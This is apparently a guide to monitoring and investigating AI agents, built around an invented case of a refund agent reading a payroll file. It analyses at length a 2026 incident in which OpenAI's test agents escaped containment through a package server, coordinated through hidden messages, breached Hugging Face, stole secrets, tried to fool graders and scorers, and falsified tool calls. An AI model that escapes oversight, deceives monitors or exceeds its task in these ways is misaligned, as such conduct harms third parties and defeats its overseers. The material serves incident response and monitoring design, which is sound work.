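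An alert should get higher priority when the agent's stated reason doesn't match the resource. The refund agent gave a reason about invoices for opening a payroll file, although it reads the invoice bucket every day. Other mismatches include a false claim about the order and a source step whose result doesn't contain the file name. The comparison should use the resource's data class rather than its name, because a bucket called "archive-7" may well hold invoices.

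Suppose that such a mismatch occurs in 60% of harmful alerts and 10% of harmless ones. Among the 25 or so mismatched alerts in a month, the probability of harm would be 2.4%, six times the original figure, which is high enough to review them first. But the other 40% of harmful alerts would have a reason that fits, and the shop would miss all of them if it closed alerts because the reason was plausible.

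### Logging, notifying, holding and stopping

| Response | Effect on the task | What it can prevent |
|---|---|---|
| Log only | none | nothing, until somebody searches the log |
| Notify a reviewer | none | later calls, if she reacts in time |
| Hold the call | waits for her decision | the call itself |
| Stop the agent | ends unfinished | all its further calls |

The choice depends on whether the shop could undo the call and how long the customer can wait. If the agent changes a customer's delivery note for the first time, the shop can restore the old text, so a notification is enough. The shop can't undo sending an email or deleting a backup, which justifies a hold. Holding all 241 alerts would interrupt about eight tickets a day, while holding only the 13 that remain after filtering would interrupt one every two or three days. A ticket held in the evening might wait until morning.

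Reads are harder to classify because they change nothing in storage but can't be undone. If the shop uses a hosted model, the harness also sends the payroll file to the model's provider with the next request. The shop should therefore hold first-time reads of payroll data for approval before they run. For less sensitive files, it could allow the read and hold the agent's next outgoing message instead, which delays fewer customers and still lets someone check the message before it is sent. Every hold also needs a default for when nobody responds, and for payroll data the default should be to refuse the read.

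Stopping an agent partway through a task can cause damage. If it has issued a refund but not closed the ticket, the agent that takes over may issue the refund again. Pausing the session keeps its state for the investigator, and removing access to one bucket lets the other refunds continue. If a planted instruction may have caused the access, the shop should also pause other sessions that have read the same text.

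### A language model as second reviewer

A language model can read the ticket, the reasoning and the surrounding calls in seconds, so it is well suited to reviewing alerts from a rule that takes little compute. Running the rule first reduces the model's false alarms. For example, a model might catch 90% of harmful accesses and wrongly flag 1% of harmless ones. If it reviewed all of the refund agent's 60,000 monthly accesses, it would raise 600 false alarms and have a precision of 0.15%. If it reviewed only the 241 alerts, it would raise two or three false alarms and have a precision of 27%. The actual precision on the alerts would probably be lower, since the rule has already removed the harmless accesses that are easiest to recognize.

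Küsters also argues in *The OpenAI-Hugging Face Incident* that recognising misconduct in a model's reasoning during one run does not mean that a monitor can raise usable alerts across millions of runs.

Model reviewers also make errors that ordinary rules don't. An instruction planted in the ticket can mislead the reviewer as well as the agent, for example with a false claim that a manager has approved the read. The harness should therefore take the approval and the data class from its own records and give them to the reviewer separately from the ticket. Agents may also tailor what they write to influence the reviewer. In July 2026, OpenAI agents on a test of hacking skills broke into Hugging Face, a company that hosts AI models and datasets. OpenAI's *Hugging Face Incident Technical Report* (2026) found that models had tried to deceive the automated graders with misleading outputs, but little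 evidence that they had tried to deceive human reviewers.

A reviewer may also refuse to answer. Hugging Face's *Security incident disclosure* (2026) reports that, during analysis of the attack, commercial models blocked requests containing real attack commands. The shop should treat a refusal as "not reviewed" and pass the alert to a person.

OpenAI's Codex has an "auto-review" mode in which a second model examines tool calls that need elevated permissions before they run, and can ask the user or block the call. In preliminary experiments, OpenAI found that this reviewer would have flagged most of the dangerous actions in each run it tested from the incident. This is encouraging for detection, but the runs were all known to be bad, so the experiments didn't measure how often the reviewer would interrupt harmless work. The shop could let a model close alerts about ordinary files, with a person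 checking a sample, and have people decide on alerts about payroll and credentials.

### The alerts before and during the Hugging Face intrusion

OpenAI had several chances to act before its agents reached Hugging Face. The agents worked in closed-off environments but could install software through Artifactory, a package server. They learned to leave messages for each other on it and later exploited its flaws to reach the internet.

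| Signal in 2026 | Response | What followed |
|---|---|---|
| Late May: an internal team saw an agent using the message board, and saw forbidden internet access | the runs continued | agents kept sharing techniques on the board |
| 27 June: a monitoring tool reported a port sweep, a search for open network connections | on-call staff advised that stopping the run was not required | agents kept control of Artifactory until it failed on 4 July |
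| 5 July: an alert after the failure | OpenAI took the server offline, revoked credentials and blocked the flaws | tests resumed on 7 July, and agents reached the internet again on 8 July |
| 19 July: unusual identity-related requests by Artifactory roles | OpenAI began stopping the runs five and a half hours later | agents read 956 stored secrets in the meantime |

The June alert detected the problem. Responders traced the port sweep to the right evaluation and found that agents were using Artifactory both as a message board and as a route through the network. They let it continue, probably because a hacking test seemed to account for hacking activity. If so, "It belongs to the evaluation" was like "Looking for a missing invoice", a true statement about the task that doesn't establish whether the agent had permission. Agents had obtained administrator access to Artifactory the day before.

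The problem in May seems to have been that the knowledge stayed with one team. OpenAI writes that even in early July, the leaders responsible for incident response did not appreciate the message board or its significance. They treated the failure mainly as a break-in to one server. *Now we have a timeline of the OpenAI accidental attack* (Willison, 2026) recounts how the agents then found a new way to leave messages, by writing them into directory names.

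The Next Web's headline, *OpenAI says earlier signals could have prevented the Hugging Face breach*, overstates what OpenAI said, which was that some signals "could have triggered an earlier response". Stopping the runs in June would have removed the agents' access at the time, but the later attack used a different flaw, so nobody can be sure that stopping them would have prevented the breach.

The 19 July alert shows why a fast response matters. The alert came at 12:03 UTC. By 14:43, the agents had read the secrets, including credentials for the monitoring tool that had raised the alert. Responders didn't begin stopping the runs until 17:37.

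Hugging Face used a language model to sort security signals from daily noise, and it credits the correlation of those signals with revealing the attack. Correlation means looking for several weak signals that share a session, credential or machine. Suppose that 2% of the shop's 4,500 monthly refund sessions contain a first-time access, 2% a series of refusals and 2% a message to a new address. Each signal alone would flag 90 sessions a month. If the signals were independent, all three would appear in the same harmless session about once every two years. They aren't fully independent, since a moved folder can cause both refusals and first-time accesses, but the combination would still be rare.

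However, the correlation came late. According to noze's *Hugging Face publishes the technical timeline of the intrusion* (2026), several layers of Hugging Face's security produced signals, but nothing raised their severity or connected them during the attack. The agents first ran a command on a production machine on Saturday 11 July. Their last recorded action came 46 hours later, on Monday afternoon, after the security team had cut off their network access. Fortune reports that most of the roughly 17,600 actions in the attack failed, so a rule that ignores failed requests would have discarded much of the evidence.

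### An owner and a deadline for every alert

Both companies have since changed who must respond and how fast. Hugging Face now pages a responder within minutes of a severe signal, on any day of the week. OpenAI aims to notify its security and research staff within 30 minutes of a worrying sign in a model's reasoning or actions, and pages them around the clock for the most severe signs. It expects them to pause the activity if they can't confirm within 30 minutes that the alert is false. OpenAI is also working on software that would end an evaluation if nobody responds, and on clearer rules about who may pause one.

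The most useful change is the default. In June, the run continued because nobody had shown that it needed to stop. Under the new rule, a severe alert stops the run unless somebody shows that it can continue. The shop could write down its own defaults like this:

| Alert | Owner | Deadline | If the deadline passes |
|---|---|---|---|
| First access to payroll or credentials | security engineer on call | 30 minutes | the agent loses access to that resource |
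| First access to another bucket | team that runs the agent | next working day | the alert goes to the security engineer |
| New file in a familiar bucket | nobody, unless a filter keeps it | none | the record stays searchable |

The owner should be a named person on a rota, because people who share a mailbox can each assume that someone else is checking it. The owner needs permission to pause the agent without first finding its developer, and access to earlier alerts for the same agent and resource, including those colleagues closed. At a precision of 7%, about 13 of every 14 forced pauses would be unnecessary. That is tolerable if each pause blocks a single bucket for an hour, but not if it halts all refunds.

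## Investigating an incident from calls and reasoning

Pausing the refund agent stops it from opening more payroll files. The shop still needs to find out how the read came about, where the data went and whether other sessions did the same. An investigator can work through these steps:

1. Copy the logs, the model's inputs and the current instructions and tools before anyone repairs or restarts the system.
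2. Fix the scope by writing down the questions, dates and systems, and select sessions by a rule that someone else could repeat.
3. Build a timeline from the harness's records and the logs of the systems that received the calls.
4. Find the first departure from the task, meaning the earliest action that the task and its rules did not cover.
5. Read the recorded reasoning just before and after that action.
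6. Write down rival explanations, and what else each would lead you to expect in the record.
7. Check those expectations against what the agent did.
8. State which evidence is missing and which conclusions it could change.

### The payroll read from timeline to finding

Repairs can destroy evidence. If an engineer fixes the storage search before anyone copies its settings, nobody can repeat the search that returned the payroll file. The model's provider may also retire the version the agent used, so any reruns should happen early.

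For the scope, the investigator takes session S-7734 and every session in the past 90 days in which the agent's role opened payroll data or tried to. She then puts the session's events in order (all details are invented):

| Time (UTC) | Source | Event |
|---|---|---|
| 10:41:12 | harness, step 9 | opened the August invoices and found none for order 80417 |
| 10:41:30 | harness, step 10 | looked up the order, placed on 31 August |
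| 10:41:52 | harness, step 11 | searched all storage for "export" and received 14 file names |
| 10:42:07 | harness, step 12 | requested the payroll export |
| 10:42:07 | bucket's log | sent the file, request 7KD2-551 |
| 10:42:40 | harness, step 13 | emailed the customer |

The bucket's log originally put the read at 10:42:04, about three seconds before the harness asked for the file, so one of the clocks must be wrong. Because both logs contain the request number, the investigator can measure the difference and shift all the bucket's entries by the same amount. Without this correction, she might put events from different systems in the wrong order.

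The read at step 12 is the first departure because it broke the shop's payroll rule. The search at step 11 broke no rule, but it covered all storage when the agent needed only invoices. She should record both steps, since the shop may prevent the next incident more easily by narrowing the search.

Reasoning from after the read can be as useful as reasoning from before it. Suppose the summary at step 12 is "Checking the August export for the invoice", and the one at step 13 is "The file lists salaries, not orders. Asking the customer for the order confirmation." The later passage suggests that the contents surprised the model. She compares this with the rest of the record:

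| Explanation | What it predicts | What she finds |
|---|---|---|
| Mistake | a file name that fits the search, and no use of the salaries | the name contains the order date, and the email contains no salary data |
| Planted instruction | text in the model's input that asks for the file or says where to send it | no such text in the ticket or in the results of steps 1 to 11 |
| Deliberate breach of scope | a sign that the model knew the file was off limits | no sign in the summaries |

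A planted instruction is now very unlikely, provided the harness saved the whole input. A mistake is the most likely explanation, but a model that knowingly opened the file and found nothing useful might have sent the same email. The summary could also have left out a remark about the bucket's name.

The investigator can rerun step 12 in a copy of the system with dummy salaries, 50 times with the original instructions and 50 times with an added sentence that payroll files are off limits. If the agent opens the file 30 times without the sentence and never with it, a clearer instruction would probably have prevented the read. If it still opens the file 25 times with the sentence, the shop has a model that ignores limits it has been given. Reruns show how the agent tends to behave but can't prove what happened in the original session.

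She can report that the agent opened one payroll file without approval after an overly broad search, and that the customer received none of its contents. She should add that the record doesn't show whether the model recognised the file as payroll before opening it.

### What Hugging Face learned from actions alone

Hugging Face, OpenAI and a team from METR and Redwood Research have each published an investigation of the July 2026 intrusion into Hugging Face by OpenAI's agents. Hugging Face's team had records of the agents' actions but not their reasoning.

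Schneier on Security's *More on the OpenAI Agent’s Attack on Hugging Face* (2026) quotes Hugging Face's account of its evidence. The company's platform logs covered activity on its own systems. While stopping the intrusion, it also recovered some of the agents' logs from an outside server the agents had used as a base. By matching the two sets of logs, the team could connect the agents' commands with their effects.

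The team recovered about 17,600 actions from between 02:28 UTC on 9 July and 14:14 on 13 July, an average of nearly three a minute, and grouped them into about 6,280 clusters. Reconstructing the actions by hand was impractical, according to *A technical timeline of the July 2026 attack on Hugging Face*, a link-blog post with longer extracts from the company's account.

After hosted models refused the material, Hugging Face ran analysis agents on its own computers with GLM-5.2, an open-weight model. The agents took hours instead of the usual days to rebuild the timeline, list the credentials the intruders had touched and separate real damage from decoys. Running the model in-house also kept the credentials in the logs inside the company. Willison (2026), in *Anatomy of a Frontier Lab Agent Intrusion*, calls the timeline extremely detailed.

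When Hugging Face disclosed the intrusion on 16 July, it could not yet tell from the actions which model had driven it. OpenAI contacted the company the next day, but only as a customer asking whether its own data was affected. On 20 July, OpenAI's responders found Hugging Face credentials among files they had preserved from a storage account the agents had used. Hugging Face had already replaced two of these credentials during its own response. It had also found the same storage account and the name of an OpenAI server while investigating. These matches let investigators connect the two cases without relying on what the agents had written.

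Hugging Face could only infer the motive. The only customer content the agents had accessed was in five datasets that appeared to concern hacking tests, so the company concluded that the agents wanted to steal the test solutions. Its summary circulates in two versions. In the version quoted on Schneier on Security, the datasets' names and files "suggest a connection" to the tests, while the link-blog extract states as fact that the datasets held solutions. Unless someone has checked the contents, the first wording is better because it includes the evidence for the conclusion.

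Adrien Carreira, who helped write the timeline, told Fortune that the agent made every destructive request to the cloud service in a mode that only simulates the result. He took this as a sign of caution, but the agent could also have been checking which permissions it had before using them. It isn't possible to tell which from the requests alone.

### What the reasoning added

Wijk and colleagues, the team from METR and Redwood Research, had about 1,300 transcripts with the agents' raw chains of thought. They also had the messages that the agents had left for each other on OpenAI's package server. To study motives, they took 100 agents that joined the attack during its busiest hour for new participants, and had a model tag every reason each agent expressed:

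| Reason for joining | Agents out of 100 |
|---|---|
| Information about the scorer, or access to it | 97 |
| A solution to the task, or records of other agents' attempts | 89 |
| Shared infrastructure or credentials | 66 |
| Opportunistic exploration | 44 |
| An assignment from another agent | 25 |
| Resetting the system the agent was supposed to attack | 25 |
| Helping other agents | 21 |

When the model had to assign each agent one main motive, it tagged about 60% as trying to understand or reach the scorer (the program that grades the test) and about 30% as trying to find solutions or other agents' attempts. Wijk and colleagues did not have time to check these tags in detail, and they say the two motives were often hard to separate.

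Hugging Face had therefore identified a real motive, but probably not the main one. Many of the agents had tasks that were impossible to solve in the intended way. Within hours, they had worked out how to produce the expected answer to any task. But they believed the scorer would read their transcripts and reject any answer obtained improperly, so they looked for ways to fool it. As far as Wijk and colleagues know, OpenAI used no such check, and the agents could have received full marks by submitting the answers they already had.

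Hugging Face's logs could not have revealed this false belief, because an agent downloads a dataset the same way whether it wants the solutions or clues about the grading. The agent's motive matters for prevention, because better protection of the solutions would have done little to stop agents that already had the answers. Removing the impossible tasks might have kept many of them from looking for a way to cheat.

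The agents' actions support this account of their motive. Some risked or ended their own runs in experiments meant to show the others how the scoring worked, which an agent that only wanted the solution to its own task would have little reason to do. The fall in activity on 12 July is weaker evidence. The agents may have been disappointed at finding nothing useful about the scorer, but a large share of them, including the main coordinators, had stopped running at about 01:30 that day, and Wijk and colleagues think an outside process probably ended them.

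The transcripts also contain evidence about whether the agents knew they were exceeding their task. One wrote, "The user only authorizes target server, not HF infra." Another refused to take part because it considered the activity malicious. A third avoided restarting or deleting Hugging Face's machines for ethical reasons. This supports Carreira's reading for at least that agent, although it kept using stolen credentials.

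Wijk and colleagues searched 10 to 30 transcripts for this kind of awareness and found no agent that thought the attack was an intended part of the task. Even if the sample was random, the true share of agents that thought so could be as high as about 26% if they searched 10 transcripts, or 10% if they searched 30. The transcripts are strong evidence that awareness was common, but not that it was universal.

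Reasoning can also record actions that agents considered but did not take. One agent thought about emailing the owner of a private dataset and asked the others for permission. Another objected that this would be social engineering (manipulating a person to gain access), and the first agent dropped the idea. Because it never sent the email, Hugging Face's logs could not contain any record of this.

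Very few transcripts show an agent considering whether to tell a human about the attack. A search of all the transcripts found ten possible cases, and the investigators judged three to six of them to be real, which is less than 0.5% of the transcripts. None of these agents alerted a human. Some wrote that reporting wasn't their task, some saw no way to do it, and some reported problems to the other agents instead. The transcripts are better evidence that agents didn't alert a human than that they never thought of it, because models can leave considerations out of their reasoning and the search may have missed cases.

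### Missing transcripts and reconstructed times

The conclusions changed considerably as the investigators received more data. They worked at OpenAI's offices for six days over three visits. During the first two visits, they had about 285 transcripts, which OpenAI had assembled by searching for signs of the intrusion. According to OpenAI's later check, these transcripts covered only about 30% of the agents' activity in the attack.

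For the third visit, OpenAI used a simpler rule and searched for every agent in the hacking test that had used the main message board. This produced 1,196 transcripts, some of which the investigators already had. They found only then that agents had falsified some tool calls, and that "PHASEONE" was an agent's name, not a project phase. Selecting transcripts by the known steps of an attack tends to leave out whatever the investigators don't yet know about.

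A check of 100 random messages from the board traced 93 to the exact action that posted them and six more only to an agent. Coverage was slightly over 90% because some transcripts ended too early or lost sections when the agents' working environments were reset.

The board also had gaps. OpenAI replaced the package server on 6 July, so the new one lacked the earlier messages, and the investigators saw only one transcript from before that date. By the time OpenAI copied the new board on 20 July, agents had gained administrator access to the machines it ran on. Wijk and colleagues think agents probably didn't alter the messages, but they can't rule it out.

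The transcripts gave approximate start and end times for each agent but no times for individual actions. OpenAI said that it could not reconstruct these within the time and computing power available. The investigators therefore looked for places where an agent had happened to see the real time, for example in a reply from a website, and spread the entries between two such places evenly. If an agent saw the times $t_a$ and $t_b$ with $n$ entries between them, the estimated time of entry $k$ is

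$$\hat{t}_k = t_a + \frac{k}{n}\,(t_b - t_a)$$

If an agent saw that the time was 14:00 and, 40 entries later, 14:20, its tenth entry would have come at about 14:05, assuming every entry took equally long. But if the tenth entry was a search that ran for 15 minutes, the eleventh came at about 14:16, more than ten minutes later than estimated.

The investigators tested the method by hiding about 139,000 known times and estimating them from their neighbours. The median error was about 12 seconds, and 99.8% of the estimates were within five minutes, but the worst was about nine hours off. The test favoured the method, because known times tend to occur close together. The investigators could follow the attack from hour to hour, but they couldn't reliably tell which of two agents had an idea first if they had it only minutes apart. The refund agent's harness avoids this problem by recording the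 time of every call.

### Using models to read the logs

No team could have read this material in six days, so Wijk and colleagues delegated most of the analysis to agents running GPT-5.6 Sol, which produced well over a thousand pages. The analysis used roughly $400,000 in free credits from OpenAI, or about $300 per transcript.

The analysis agents made errors that went unnoticed for some time. One missed a large amount of data for a chart, and another invented differences between two sets of transcripts. They also tended to adopt the viewpoint of the agent they were reading about. One agent had submitted a malicious change to Hugging Face's code with a harmless-looking description, and the analysis agent failed to say clearly that this was deceptive. The investigators asked another analysis agent to review the case, and it suggested that the first analysis agent might have made the behaviour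 sound too serious.

GPT-5.6 Sol was also an awkward choice for the analysis because about 5% of the agents in the attack had run on it. Wijk and colleagues found no specific case of the model lying in its analysis, but they aren't confident they would have noticed. They say a reasonable human researcher with enough time would have avoided most of its errors.

Benchmarks also suggest that models have trouble finding the step where an agent's work goes wrong. *Which Agent Causes Task Failures and When?* (Zhang, Yin and colleagues, 2025) introduced Who&When, a benchmark of failure logs from 127 multi-agent systems. For each failure, people marked the agent responsible and the decisive step, the earliest mistake whose correction would have turned the failure into a success. The best accuracy was 53.5% for identifying the agent and 14.2% for identifying the step. On *TRAIL* (Deshpande, Gangal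 and colleagues, 2025), which tests how well models find and classify errors in 148 annotated traces, the best model at the time scored 11%.

These scores are from 2025, and newer models may do much better, but the methods that Nian, Cao and colleagues tested in 2026 also usually missed the faulty step, even in intact transcripts. The task is hard partly because the decisive step can be a matter of judgement. In the payroll case, one careful person might choose the search and another the read, and a benchmark that accepts only one answer would mark the other wrong. People wrote the reference answers for Who&When and TRAIL, so the models' scores show how often they matched those answers, not how often people would agree with each other.

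The shop can reasonably use a model to propose candidates for the first departure, but a person should check the steps around each one. This is easier if every claim in the analysis links to the records behind it:

| Claim | Evidence | What the claim rests on |
|---|---|---|
| The agent read the payroll export | harness record of step 12; bucket request 7KD2-551 | two separate systems |
| Nobody approved the read | approval field at step 12 | the harness alone |
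| The customer received no salary data | full text of the email at step 13 | a comparison of the email with the file |
| The model expected a list of orders | rationale at step 12; summary at step 13 | the model's own account |

A program can check that request 7KD2-551 exists and that a quoted sentence appears in the summary, but a person has to decide whether the evidence supports the claim. The last column shows which claims would no longer be supported if one source turned out to be unreliable. For example, the finding about the read would still hold if the harness were faulty, but the finding about approval might not.

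Wijk and colleagues disclose in footnotes that they lost track of which agent wrote one of the passages they quote, and that they pieced together another exchange after leaving OpenAI's offices, when they could no longer check the original. Saving a record number with each quotation would have let them check both before they left.

### Who controlled the evidence

OpenAI set the dates of the investigation, 26 June to 13 July, and agreed with the investigators on seven questions. These covered which models took part, what the agents did, and how they reasoned and cooperated. They did not cover how the behaviour had arisen in training, whether it was part of a wider pattern, or how well OpenAI's safeguards and response had worked.

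OpenAI could also remove any non-public information from the published report. It limited direct quotations from the agents' reasoning to thirty passages, while the investigators' private version had more than a hundred, so the published report paraphrases many of them. Wijk and colleagues say that, except where noted, OpenAI removed nothing else important to their conclusions, but readers cannot check this.

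Critics objected that the investigators couldn't explain the agents' cooperation without the records of how it began, and that they should have withdrawn or protested more loudly when those records were out of scope. The objection has some merit. Agents had been leaving each other messages since May, and OpenAI reports that the agents that set up the July board had been trained while an earlier one existed, which may explain much of what they did in July. But the report lists the origins of the behaviour among the topics it leaves out, so the objection weakens conclusions about causes more than the findings about what the agents did and wrote in July.

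A second concern is that the investigators depend on the companies they investigate. They took no payment apart from the credits, but METR's work relies on good relations with AI developers. In a footnote, Wijk and colleagues acknowledge knowing that a harsh report might discourage companies from inviting outsiders in again. They say this affected some of their judgement calls during drafting, editing and redaction, but that they stand by their substantive claims. The disclosure is unusually candid, but readers can't tell from it which passages were affected.

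OpenAI's cooperation also improved the report. It invited the investigators back twice after they described gaps in their data, and eventually gave them most of what they had asked for. But they couldn't query the model behind about 95% of the agents, or test their explanations with reruns, because OpenAI had cut off access to it after the incident.

The shop would face similar conflicts on a smaller scale if the team that built the refund agent investigated the payroll read. That team knows the system best and should help interpret the logs, but someone else should choose which sessions to review and be able to request more. The final report should list every request for evidence that the team refused or could not meet.
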